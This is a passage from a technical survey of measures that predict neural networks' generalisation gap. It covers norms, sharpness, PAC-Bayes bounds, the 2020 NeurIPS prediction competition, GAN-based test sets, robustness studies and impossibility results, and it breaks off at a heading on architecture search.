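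They tested four corrected norms by training the same convolutional network to zero training error on subsets of CIFAR-10, with true and with random labels. All four norms were higher for random labels, and the difference grew with the number of examples. But random labels are an easy test, since they can increase the gap by 75 points. Among networks trained on true labels, norms have predicted the gap much less well. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, found that many of them tend to fall as the gap rises, and Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, report that a small change in the learning rate can reverse the trend of the path norm.

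### Sharpness

Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights are slightly perturbed. For weights $w$ and a perturbation $u$, one can take the average rise under random noise or the largest rise within a small distance $\rho$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)}[L_S(w+u)] - L_S(w) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{\lVert u \rVert \le \rho} L_S(w+u) - L_S(w)$$

The average version requires adding noise to the weights several times and measuring the training loss each time. The other version requires searching for the most harmful perturbation, usually by following the gradient of the loss upwards.

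Close to a minimum, changing a weight raises the loss by about half the curvature times the square of the change. Moving a weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 if the curvature is 2, and by 1 if the curvature is 200. The informal argument for sharpness as a complexity measure is that the true loss has its minima at slightly different weights from the training loss. In a flat region, this small shift changes the loss very little.

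The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the loss's curvature in all directions. *Flatness After All?* (2025) approximates it from the training data and computes a quantity that roughly counts the directions in which the loss curves noticeably. It reports a Kendall correlation of 0.84 between this quantity and the generalisation gap in experiments with small networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

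Sharpness also depends on how the weights are scaled. If two successive weights are both 1, adding 0.1 to the second changes their product from 1 to 1.1. If we rescale them to 10 and 0.1, the network computes the same function, but adding 0.1 to the second weight now doubles the product. A perturbation of fixed size can therefore do far more damage to one of two networks that compute the same function. Neyshabur and colleagues argue that sharpness alone cannot guarantee a small gap and that one has to consider it together with the size of the weights.

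### The PAC-Bayes bound

The PAC-Bayes bound combines the two. It concerns a distribution $Q$ over networks, usually the trained weights plus random noise. It also requires a second distribution $P$, fixed before seeing the training data, such as the same noise around the initial weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, the following inequality holds for every $Q$ at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples:

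$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}[L_D(f_w)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}[L_S(f_w)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The left-hand side is the average true loss of the noisy networks, and the first term on the right is their average training loss, so the square root bounds their average gap. $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much $Q$ differs from $P$. The last term in the numerator depends on $\delta$, the accepted probability that the bound fails, and is usually tiny compared with the divergence.

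If both distributions use Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, centred on the trained weights $w$ and the initial weights $w_0$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P) = \frac{\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

More noise makes this term smaller, but it also raises the average training loss, by exactly the average sharpness. A network in a flat region tolerates more noise and so gets a tighter bound. Suppose training on 50,000 examples has moved the weights a distance of 20, and $\delta$ is 5%. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the square root is 0.89, and the bound guarantees almost nothing. With $\sigma = 0.2$, it is 0.22, which is informative if the network still classifies its training data well under that much noise. Even then, the bound covers only the noisy networks, and the trained network itself could do worse.

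To rank networks, researchers compare the largest $\sigma$ that a network tolerates with the size of its weights or the distance they have moved. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures*, sharpness measures of this kind performed best overall. However, Zhang and Louis find that one of the most trusted, which uses the weights' distance from zero, does not detect any differences in the complexity of the training data. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) keeps the two quantities separate and fits a linear regression of the gap on both, so the data determine how much each one counts.

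### Predicting accuracy from weight statistics alone

One can also fit the formula by regression, using only the weights as input. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small convolutional networks, 30,000 on each of four image datasets. All had the same structure, with 4,970 weights in four layers, but differed in settings such as the optimiser, learning rate and dropout rate.

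For each layer, the researchers calculated the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of the weights, and the same seven statistics of the biases, which gave 56 numbers per network. For each dataset, they fitted an ensemble of decision trees to 15,000 of the networks and predicted the test accuracy of the rest. R squared was between 0.984 and 0.993 across the datasets. On greyscale CIFAR-10 it was 0.984, compared with 0.970 when the trees used all 4,970 weights and 0.934 when they used only the training settings.

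The predictors also ranked networks trained on a dataset they had not been fitted to. Kendall's correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.60 to 0.80 on this dataset, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 on the original datasets.

But predicting accuracy provides little evidence about predicting the gap. The networks were too small to overfit, so their training and test accuracies were nearly the same, and a predictor of training accuracy would have scored just as well. Unterthiner and colleagues checked this on the large CIFAR-10 residual networks that Google had released with the margin experiments. For three widths of network, the predictions' correlation with test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32, and their correlation with training accuracy was higher, at 0.30, 0.62 and 0.50. Ranking the networks by training accuracy gave correlations with test accuracy of 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64.

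Unterthiner and colleagues also found a weakness in those margin experiments. Google had trained three networks with each combination of settings, differing only in their random starting point, and networks with the same settings could end up in both the fitting and test sets. Their gaps varied about a hundred times less than the gaps across all the networks, so a regression could do well by matching test networks to combinations of settings in the fitting set. To avoid this, Unterthiner and colleagues trained only one network per combination.

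### The 2020 competition

The NeurIPS 2020 competition "Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning" tested complexity measures on networks that the measures' designers could not examine. Each of its eight tasks was a set of image classifiers with nearly perfect training accuracy, and Mouton later tested margins on the same sets. Participants could download two tasks and submit code to a leaderboard for another two, but saw their results on the last four only in the final ranking. The code could run for about five minutes per network.

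The scoring had to avoid rewarding measures that merely detect a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training, such as depth or dropout rate. Suppose a task has two shallow networks, with gaps of 30 and 28 points, and two deep ones, with gaps of 20 and 18. The negative of the layer count correctly ranks both shallow networks above both deep ones. But it scores zero, because it adds nothing for someone who already knows the depths and cannot distinguish between networks of equal depth. To score well, a measure would also have to rank the network with a gap of 30 above the one with 28, and the one with 20 above the one with 18.

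In general, Jiang and colleagues, the organisers, choose a set of hyperparameters $\mathcal{O}$ and group the networks that have the same values for them. For every pair of networks in a group, they record which has the larger gap ($V_g$) and which has the higher value of the measure ($V_\mu$). They then compute

$$\frac{I(V_g; V_\mu \mid \mathcal{O})}{H(V_g \mid \mathcal{O})}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about which gap is larger once the hyperparameters are known. The numerator, called conditional mutual information, is the part of this uncertainty that the measure removes. The score is the lowest ratio across different choices of $\mathcal{O}$, typically two hyperparameters at a time. Most publications multiply it by 100.

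A measure that orders 75% of the pairs in every group correctly scores 19, and one that orders 90% correctly scores 53, so a score that seems low can reflect a fairly good ranking. A measure that orders 75% of the pairs in every group incorrectly also scores 19, because mutual information is the same whether the relationship is positive or negative.

Norms and sharpness did poorly by this standard. In *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, Natekar and Sharma (2020) tested them on the two downloadable tasks, where sharpness scored 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 15.9 on house numbers, and a product of layer norms divided by the score lead scored 1.5 and 5.1. Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022) point out in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* that none of the three leading teams used a theoretical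 bound.

### The winning measure

Natekar and Sharma won by multiplying a measure of how tightly the classes cluster in a hidden layer by the network's error rate on mixtures of training images.

To get the first number, they pass a batch of training images through the network's first layer and shrink the outputs by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. For each class $i$, they compute the average output $\mu_i$ and the scatter $S_i$, the typical distance of the class's images from that average. They then compare every two classes by

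$$\frac{S_i + S_j}{\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert}$$

Two classes with scatters of 2 and 3 get a value of 0.5 if their centres are 10 apart, and 1.25 if they are 4 apart. The standard Davies–Bouldin index averages each class's highest value, which comes from the class it overlaps with most. Natekar and Sharma found that averaging each class's values over all the other classes worked better on most tasks. Because the index is a ratio of distances, it does not depend on the scale of the layer's outputs, and they use it to compare networks of different shapes.

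For the second number, they average two training images of the same class pixel by pixel and check whether the network still assigns the mixture to that class. The mixing error is the share of misclassified images over many such mixtures. A network that classifies every training image correctly can still misclassify mixtures of them. Wrongly labelled images also raise the error, since the network may well assign a mixture of a cat with a dog labelled "cat" to another class.

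A network with a clustering index of 0.5 and a mixing error of 10% scores 0.05. One with an index of 1.25 and an error of 30% scores 0.375, so it should have the larger gap. The calculation needs no gradients and no other networks with known gaps. According to Natekar and Sharma, 1% of the training images can be enough for a reasonable estimate.

On the four final tasks, the product scored 44.0 for flowers, 25.9 for CIFAR-10 with augmented data, 12.6 for pets and 9.2 for clothing, an average of 22.9. It scored zero on the downloadable CIFAR-10 task, where the clustering index could reach 25.2 only when its designers chose a later layer to suit that task.

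The leaderboard was a poor guide to the winner. Another of the team's entries, the average margin on mixed images, averaged 38.9 on the two leaderboard tasks, while the product averaged only 23.9. On the final tasks, the margin entry fell to 13.9. Mouton reports that the winning team's score dropped by 41% and the runner-up's by 76%. The runner-up's measure tested how well networks coped with altered training images, such as flipped or cropped ones. Methods of that type were especially prone to overfitting the development tasks, according to Mouton's account of the organisers' review, *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021). Alterations that are harmless in one dataset may matter in another, and some of the networks had already trained on altered images.

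### Perturbation response curves

The mixing error uses only equal mixtures. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021) instead vary the share of the second image from 0 to one half and plot the network's accuracy against that share. They do this for pairs of images from the same class and for pairs from different classes, where the correct answer is the class with the larger share.

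They summarise the curve with a Gi-score, adapted from the Gini coefficient of income inequality. The score uses a running total of accuracy, added up from no mixing to each level of mixing, and compares it with the running total for a network that is always right. It is the area between the two running totals as a fraction of the area under the ideal one. Two networks with 80% accuracy on equal mixtures have the same mixing error, but the Gi-score is 0.07 if accuracy declines steadily from 100% and 0.20 if it drops to 80% with the slightest mixing and stays there. A second summary, the Pal-score, compares the areas at high and low levels of mixing.

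The table shows the competition scores for same-class mixtures of input images. The last column combines the Gi-score with accuracy on equal mixtures.

| Training data | Role in the competition | Winning product | Equal mixtures only | Gi-score | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | download | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| House numbers | download | 32.1 | 22.8 | 41.8 | 38.1 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | leaderboard | 31.8 | 30.3 | 23.0 | 33.8 |
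| CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | leaderboard | 15.9 | 19.5 | 11.5 | 20.3 |
| Flowers | final | 44.0 | 35.3 | 42.4 | 40.1 |
| Pets | final | 12.6 | 10.0 | 16.2 | 13.2 |
| Clothing | final | 9.2 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | final | 25.9 | 14.2 | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Average | | 21.4 | 17.5 | 21.4 | 23.6 |

Using the whole curve raises the average by about four points over equal mixtures alone, and the clustering index raises it by as much. The combination has the highest average, but it needs a whole set of networks to weight its two parts, so it cannot assess a single network. Its lead over the winner is also small, and Schiff and colleagues had access to all eight tasks when they tried many variants. One of these, the average of two Pal-scores, reached 24.8 on the first CIFAR-10 task, where the others fail, but only 1.6 on CINIC-10 with batch normalisation. Mouton objects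 that measures published after the competition generally ignore the separation between development and final tasks, which makes their scores less trustworthy.

### Topological summaries of activations

Ballester and colleagues measure how strongly the outputs of hidden units correlate over 2,000 training images. They treat strongly correlated units as close together, link units at increasing distances, and record the distances at which separate groups merge and loops appear and fill in. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the measured gap from the averages and standard deviations of these distances. On new networks from the two downloadable tasks, its R squared was 0.56 for CIFAR-10 and 0.93 for house numbers, compared with −0.05 and 0.95 for a regression on the winning product. However, the topological summaries also clearly separate the networks by depth, so part of their success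 may come from detecting depth, a hyperparameter that strongly affects the gap.

### Synthetic test sets

*On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) replaces the held-out set with images generated by a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generator's images more realistic.

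One method trains a GAN to generate images of a requested class, using the same labelled images as the classifier. The GAN then generates at least as many images as the training set contains, in the same class proportions. The classifier's accuracy on these images is the predicted test accuracy, and subtracting it from the training accuracy gives the predicted gap. The same GAN can be used for every classifier trained on the dataset.

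They tested this on classifiers from several well-known families, trained with different settings. They used the synthetic accuracy directly as the prediction of test accuracy, without any regression on measured test accuracies. On CIFAR-10, this gave an R squared of 0.80 and a Kendall correlation of 0.85. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 0.92 and 0.80. On the 756 networks from the margin experiments, a regression with only two parameters gave an R squared of 0.92 to 0.995 across the three pools, compared with 0.81 to 0.96 for the margin regression.

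Zhang and colleagues also ran the method on six of the eight competition tasks. It scored 62.6 on the first CIFAR-10 task and between 30.3 and 53.6 on the other five, and beat all three leading teams on four of the six.

Although the generator has learned only from the training images, the images it generates can reveal errors that the training set conceals, much as mixtures do, if they resemble real images closely enough. This is possible because the classifier was not trained on them. The GAN's design also adds knowledge about natural images. Other researchers had developed such designs on standard datasets like CIFAR-10, which may partly explain the best results.

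Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation by comparing the outputs of the classifiers' last hidden layer for training, test and generated images. For all 216 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, the generated images were closer to the test images than the training images were. For networks with at least 97% training accuracy, the generated images were also closer to the test images than to the training images, even though the GAN had learned to imitate the training images. A plausible reason is that training pulls a classifier's own training images into unusually tidy clusters, while the test and generated images are both new to it. The researchers know of no theory that fully explains the result.

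The method can underestimate or overestimate the gap. A generator that copied training images would give a predicted gap of almost zero, while one that produced poor or wrongly labelled images would make every classifier appear worse than it is. The GAN's training also affects accuracy. When the researchers cropped and flipped only the real images shown to the discriminator, the predictions became clearly less accurate for classifiers trained without cropping and flipping.

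The method does not link the gap to any property of the network, which is a drawback for theorists and the reason Mouton hesitates to call it a complexity measure. That matters less to someone who only wants to save labelled data. The more serious problem for them is that Zhang and colleagues left out two competition tasks, flowers and pets, which have 2,040 and 3,680 training images. Standard GAN training did not work well on datasets so small and uneven, and these are where holding out data does the most harm.

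## How well the predictions hold when training conditions change

A measure can track the generalisation gap closely in one collection of networks and fail in another. The winning entry in the 2020 competition, for example, did well on networks trained on flower images but failed on the first CIFAR-10 task. Anyone applying a gap predictor to a new network therefore needs to know whether it still works when the depth, optimiser, dataset or training-set size changes.

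### Changing one setting at a time

For *Fantastic Generalization Measures*, Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, width, optimiser and weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at every step). They trained a convolutional network with each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, five times on CIFAR-10 and once on photographs of house numbers. This produced more than 10,000 networks, for which they computed over 40 complexity measures.

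The researchers stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01. If they had trained every network for the same number of steps, some would have fitted their data better than others, and training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap. Even with this stopping rule, the small remaining differences in training loss had an average rank correlation of 0.15 with the gap. The researchers also left out data augmentation, because networks trained with it often could not reach that loss.

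A measure's score for learning rate is the Kendall's correlation between the measure and the generalisation gap within a group of three networks that differ only in learning rate, averaged over all such groups. The overall score is the average of the scores for learning rate and the other six hyperparameters. Like the competition's scoring, this method gives little credit to a measure that only detects a hyperparameter. A measure that detected depth and was otherwise random would have a correlation of 0.36 across all the networks together, but an overall score of only 0.11.

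| Measure | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth | Width | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Sharpness combined with weight norm | −0.36 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.55 | −0.09 | 0.36 |
| Path norm | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
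| Weight norm | −0.52 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.05 |
| Number of weights | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.91 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.83 | −0.72 | 0.53 | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| Spectral bound | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.91 | −0.24 | −0.43 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

The best measure is based on the most harmful perturbation of the weights, with large weights allowed to change more than small ones. It is the inverse of how large that perturbation can be before the training error exceeds 10%. Its average of 0.52 means that about 76% of pairs were ordered correctly, and its average on house numbers was the same.

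For comparison, the last row of the table shows the result of ranking the networks by their true gaps after the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points to each. The sharpness measure did slightly better than the noisy gap on the seven-way average, but clearly worse over the whole collection at once, with a correlation of 0.48 compared with 0.71.

The spectral bound correlated negatively with the generalisation gap for every hyperparameter. It multiplies the layers' spectral norms, each of which is the most a layer can stretch its input. Deeper networks had larger bounds but smaller gaps. Dropout caused a similar problem for several measures, because more dropout usually reduced the gap but increased the norms. Reversing the spectral bound's ranking would give an average correlation of 0.43, better than the path norm's, but the theory behind the bound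 doesn't justify the reversal.

Gradient noise, the variation in the gradient between small batches of training data, correlated positively with the generalisation gap for all seven hyperparameters. Networks that needed more training steps to reach a loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller gaps, with an average correlation of −0.28.

### Worst cases instead of averages

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averages hide failures. They judge each measure by its worst result because they believe a satisfying theory of generalisation should make reasonable predictions in every setting it is meant to cover.

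The researchers used 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size, and trained ten networks with each combination from different random starting points. They then compared combinations that differed in only one setting, such as having three blocks of layers instead of four. Each comparison gave 100 pairs of networks, and a measure's error rate is the share of pairs it ranks in the wrong order by generalisation gap. The researchers gave less weight to pairs with similar gaps, and dropped pairs whose gaps were too close to tell apart with 10,000 test images.

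Each of the 24 measures tested got every pair wrong in at least one comparison. Judging a measure by its worst comparison is severe, since one bad result fails a measure that is right almost everywhere else. Where a measure fails is more informative than whether it ever fails.

Training-set size caused the fewest problems. More data normally shrinks the gap, and most of the 24 measures predicted this correctly because they all divide by the square root of the number of training examples. But for some measures based on Frobenius norms, the quantity being divided grew fast enough with the number of examples to outweigh the division, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.

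The effect of depth was much harder to predict, and many measures were wrong in most of the comparisons. One PAC-Bayes measure, which scales its noise to the size of each weight, did well when the depth increased from three blocks to four but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all its failures came from CIFAR-10, where no measure did much better than chance for depth, even on average. In the earlier study, several measures had correlations above 0.8 for depth on the same dataset. Both studies used similar convolutional networks, but most networks in the earlier study had dropout and none in the later one did. A measure's success with depth may therefore depend on other training settings.

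Width had so little effect on the gap that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after the researchers removed the noise. Every measure had an error rate close to 100% in at least one of these. These errors matter less for choosing an architecture than the failures with depth, because a wrong prediction does little harm when the difference is too small to measure.

For changes in learning rate, norm-based measures did better than the others, although several norms had done badly on this in the earlier study.

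The measures contain some information that carries over between settings. Dziugaite and colleagues also fitted a line to predict the gap from each measure, with the same slope and intercept for all 1,000 combinations, chosen to minimise the worst error. Many measures predicted the size of the gap better than a constant did, and some PAC-Bayes measures and the path norm were among the best.

### What no bound can achieve

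A better measure might avoid some of these failures, but it cannot avoid all of them. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, study bounds of the form

$$L_D(f) \le L_S(f) + C(f, S)$$

where $C$ is a complexity measure that depends only on the trained network and its training set. They call such a bound uniformly tight if its two sides are close for every training method and every data distribution. They prove that no such bound exists when the networks are large enough relative to the data.

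An architecture's VC dimension $d$ is the largest number of inputs for which it can produce every possible labelling. Their main numerical result is that if the training set has at most $d/2$ examples, any estimate of the true error based only on the network and training set must be wrong by about 12.5 percentage points or more in many cases.

For example, suppose there are only 1,000 possible images, all equally common, and the architecture can fit any labelling of them into two classes. A network has trained on 500 of the images and classifies them all correctly. If the labels of the other 500 match the network's answers, its true error is zero. If those labels are random, the network gets about half of them wrong, and its true error is about 25%. The estimator receives the same network and training set in both cases, so its estimate must be the same. The estimate with the smallest worst-case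 error is 12.5%, which is off by about 12.5 percentage points either way.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that if a training method learns certain tasks well, no estimate of its error can be accurate on all tasks, even if the estimate takes the training method into account. Their main example uses simple arithmetic functions with 11 possible answers, where any two functions agree on only one input in 11. A training set can be consistent both with a function that the method favours and with one that it does not. The method returns the same network whichever function is correct, so the network is always right if the correct function is the favoured one, but wrong on 10 inputs in 11 if it is the other. For the methods they study, when the task is chosen at random, any estimate has a more than 40% chance of being off by about 45 percentage points or more.

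These theorems show that an accurate predictor must rely on some assumption about the data or the training method. They do not show that any particular predictor is inaccurate for photographs and ordinary training, since labels on natural images are far from random and a predictor can exploit that. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that every proposed bound state its assumption, though they acknowledge that researchers disagree about how far the results apply to published bounds. A validation set avoids the problem because it provides new labels.

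Predictors without guarantees also rely on such assumptions, usually unstated. A regression fitted to CIFAR-10 networks relies on margins and generalisation gaps being related in the same way on the next task, and synthetic test sets rely on the generator producing realistic, correctly labelled images. These assumptions may hold well for one kind of data and badly for another, and it may not be possible to tell which from the training set alone.

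### Large changes in a measure, small changes in test error

In the studies above, the gap usually changed with the training settings. Zhang and Louis instead tested whether the measures stay stable under changes that barely affect test error. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on between 100 and 50,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes.

Zhang and Louis first trained using gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of 0.01. The path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. When they switched to Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, and kept the same learning rate, the path norm was around 0.1 and rose and fell as the training set grew. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it was between 100,000 and a million for small training sets and fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the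 training set grew. Test error was much the same in all three cases.

Changing the learning rate can reverse the effect of wrong labels on the path norm. Zhang and Louis trained on 10,000 images and gradually increased the share of wrong labels, which makes the task harder. With momentum and a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as this share grew, but with a learning rate of 0.1, it rose.

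The path norm can also keep changing after a network has fitted all its training data. On Fashion-MNIST with a learning rate of 0.01, a network trained with momentum reached 100% training accuracy after about 27 passes through the data, and its path norm then slowly declined. With Adam, this took about 114 passes, and the path norm was still rising afterwards. A ranking of networks by path norm could therefore depend on when training stopped.

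The PAC-Bayes measure in the table above is less sensitive to such settings, but it can fail to distinguish between datasets. Zhang and Louis computed it for ResNet-50 on handwritten digits, clothes and CIFAR-10. For a given optimiser and number of training examples, the measure was almost the same on all three datasets, although the test errors were far apart and fell at different rates as the training set grew. It could still rank networks trained on one dataset, but it would predict nearly the same gap for a digit classifier as for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

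Even a bound close to the true error can have this weakness. Zhang and Louis examine one by Lotfi and colleagues (2022), which is calculated by compressing the network and adding a complexity term to the compressed network's training error. That training error is large and rises with the size of the training set until it is close to the test error, while the complexity term hardly changes. The bound is therefore tight mainly because the compressed network makes nearly as many mistakes on its training data as on new data.

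Zhang and Louis compared many measures by taking pairs of networks with nearly equal test error and calculating how much each measure typically differed within a pair. Path norms and standard PAC-Bayes measures varied widely. The number of weights was perfectly stable because training settings cannot change it. But it was also among the measures that correlated negatively with the gap in the earlier experiments, so stability is not evidence that a measure predicts the gap.

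One could object that a measure should respond to the optimiser, because different optimisers can produce networks that behave differently. Zhang and Louis agree, and limit their criticism to cases where the predictions and test error stay essentially the same.

### Two training schedules that give the same network

They also prove a result in which the predictions stay exactly the same, for networks whose answers do not change when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number. Normalisation layers give many modern networks this property, at least approximately.

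Doubling all the weights of such a network halves the gradient, because a given change to a weight is now a smaller fraction of it. Each step also has to be twice as long to have the same effect as before, so training needs four times the learning rate. In general, weights $c$ times as large need a learning rate $c^2$ times as large.

This makes it possible to build two equivalent schedules. The first has a constant learning rate and constant weight decay. In the second, the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay changes to match. If $w_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps of the first schedule, the second gives

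$$\tilde w_t = \alpha^{-t} w_t$$

for a constant $\alpha$ slightly below 1. With $\alpha = 0.9995$, the second network's weights are about 150 times as large after 10,000 steps, and its learning rate has grown by a factor of about 22,000. Yet both networks give the same answers at every step, so they have the same gap.

The weight norm also differs by a factor of 150, and Zhang and Louis point out that this will inflate any other measure that depends on the size of the weights. Earlier examples of this problem involved rescaling a finished network by hand. Here the training schedule causes the difference, so someone comparing networks trained with different learning-rate schedules could encounter a milder version without noticing.

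### A bound based on functions instead of weights

Zhang and Louis compare these measures with a PAC-Bayes bound that does not use the trained weights. The bound depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, and the predicted error rises as this probability falls. Such a network is more likely to fit simple, regular labels than complicated or random ones.

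For two-class versions of the three datasets, this bound was close to the measured error. It was lowest for digits, the easiest dataset, and highest for CIFAR-10, the hardest. It also reflected the different rates at which error fell with more data, and it rose smoothly as the researchers added wrong labels. The path norm and the usual PAC-Bayes measure failed these tests.

However, the bound does not use the trained network, so it gives the same value for every optimiser, learning rate and stopping time, and cannot help to choose between two training runs of the same architecture. To compute it, Zhang and Louis approximate the network by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes extremely wide networks. This approximation leaves out how ordinary networks learn new features during training, which can matter a great deal on some datasets. The bound also concerns a randomly chosen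 function that fits the data, which may do better or worse than the trained network. It is better evidence about how hard a dataset is for an architecture than about the generalisation gap of a particular trained network.

### Keeping sharpness and complexity separate

Jiang and colleagues' results seemed to show that adding a second measure to sharpness helps little. Their combination of sharpness and weight norm had an average correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.41 without the norm. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) keeps the two measures as a pair of numbers and examines whether the fixed formula for combining them had discarded useful information.

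Two networks can be compared only if one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other, in which case it should also have the smaller generalisation gap. The contradiction rate is the share of comparable pairs in which that network has the larger gap. Suppose network A has a sharpness of 2 and a complexity of 5, and network B has 3 and 7. If A's gap is larger than B's, the pair is a contradiction. A third network with a sharpness of 1 and a complexity of 9 cannot be compared with either. Measures unrelated to the gap would have a contradiction rate of about 50%.

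The researchers tried four versions of sharpness with four versions of complexity. In each main setting, they trained at least 48 networks with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay and momentum, and kept at least 24 whose training loss was at most 0.01.

Complexity can be measured by the ordinary weight norm or by the function norm, which is the size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of reference inputs after subtracting each input's average score. The function norm depends only on what the network computes, so rescaling the weights without changing the function doesn't change it. The reference inputs don't need labels.

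Sharpness measures differ mainly in the size of the perturbation. Some use the curvature at the trained weights, which describes the effect of tiny perturbations, while others measure the rise in loss after much larger ones. The table gives contradiction rates for the average rise in loss. The larger perturbations there add noise to each weight with a standard deviation of half that weight's magnitude.

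| Networks | Weight norm, tiny | Weight norm, large | Function norm, tiny | Function norm, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13 | 13.4% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 2.8% |
| WideResNet | 2.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Vision transformer, trained with AdamW | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13 without batch normalisation | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
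| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Pool of four collections, different architectures | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Pool of eight, different architectures and optimisers | 64.6% | 27.0% | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| Pool of six, different architectures and datasets | 41.0% | 30.7% | 2.2% | 2.7% |

Larger perturbations improve predictions most where tiny ones fail, as with the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The size of the perturbation matters much more than the choice between average and worst-case curvature.

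The pools are the best test of whether a measure still works under new conditions. The weight norm has contradiction rates of 27% to 31% in the pools even with large perturbations, compared with 2% to 7% for the function norm. The path norm and a product of spectral norms are less consistent than the function norm, both in the pools and in many of the separate collections.

WideResNet without batch normalisation remains unexplained. Combining large perturbations with the function norm gives a contradiction rate of 31.3%, and none of the other combinations does well either. The paper leaves open whether better measures of sharpness and complexity would be enough or whether a third factor is missing.

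A contradiction rate of 2% is not directly comparable with a rank correlation of 0.5, because it leaves out every pair of networks for which sharpness and complexity disagree. An architecture search would still have to choose between those networks, so it would need a rule for weighing sharpness against complexity. For the function norm and large perturbations, the paper's linear regression of the gap on the two measures has an R squared of 0.82 to 0.97 in the first six rows of the table. In the pool with different optimisers, R squared is only 0.32, despite the low contradiction rate. These values are for the networks used to fit the regression, so R squared may be somewhat lower on new networks.

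The definition of the gap may also favour the function norm. Jiang and colleagues used the difference in error rates, whereas this paper uses the difference between test and training loss. With cross-entropy, doubling all of a network's output scores changes none of its answers, but it roughly doubles the loss on confident mistakes on test images and lowers the loss on training images that the network already classifies correctly. It also doubles the function norm. Some of the norm's success may therefore come from detecting overconfident networks, which is more useful for predicting loss than for predicting accuracy.

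### Data from a different distribution

Changing the training dataset, as in these experiments, is different from using a trained network on data unlike its training set, which the generalisation gap does not cover. For a network used elsewhere, the total drop in accuracy has two parts:

$$A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{elsewhere}} = (A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{new}}) + (A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{elsewhere}})$$

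Here $A_{\text{new}}$ is accuracy on new data from the original source. The first part is the generalisation gap, and the second is the effect of the change in distribution. More training examples from the same source usually reduce the first part but may have little effect on the second.

Suppose two classifiers get every training scan from one hospital right. The first is 92% accurate on new scans from that hospital and 80% accurate at another hospital with a different scanner. The second is 90% accurate at the first hospital and 85% at the other. A perfect gap predictor would rank the first classifier higher because its gap is 8 points rather than 10, even though the second is more accurate at the other hospital. The detectors of doctored photographs showed a similar conflict between accuracy on unprocessed images and robustness to processing.

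## Ranking candidate architectures by how they train

A neural architecture search usually trains all its candidates on the same data with the same settings. This avoids some of the ways gap predictors fail when training conditions change. But the candidates often fit that data to very different degrees, and most never finish training, which makes a predicted generalisation gap harder to use.

### The search loop

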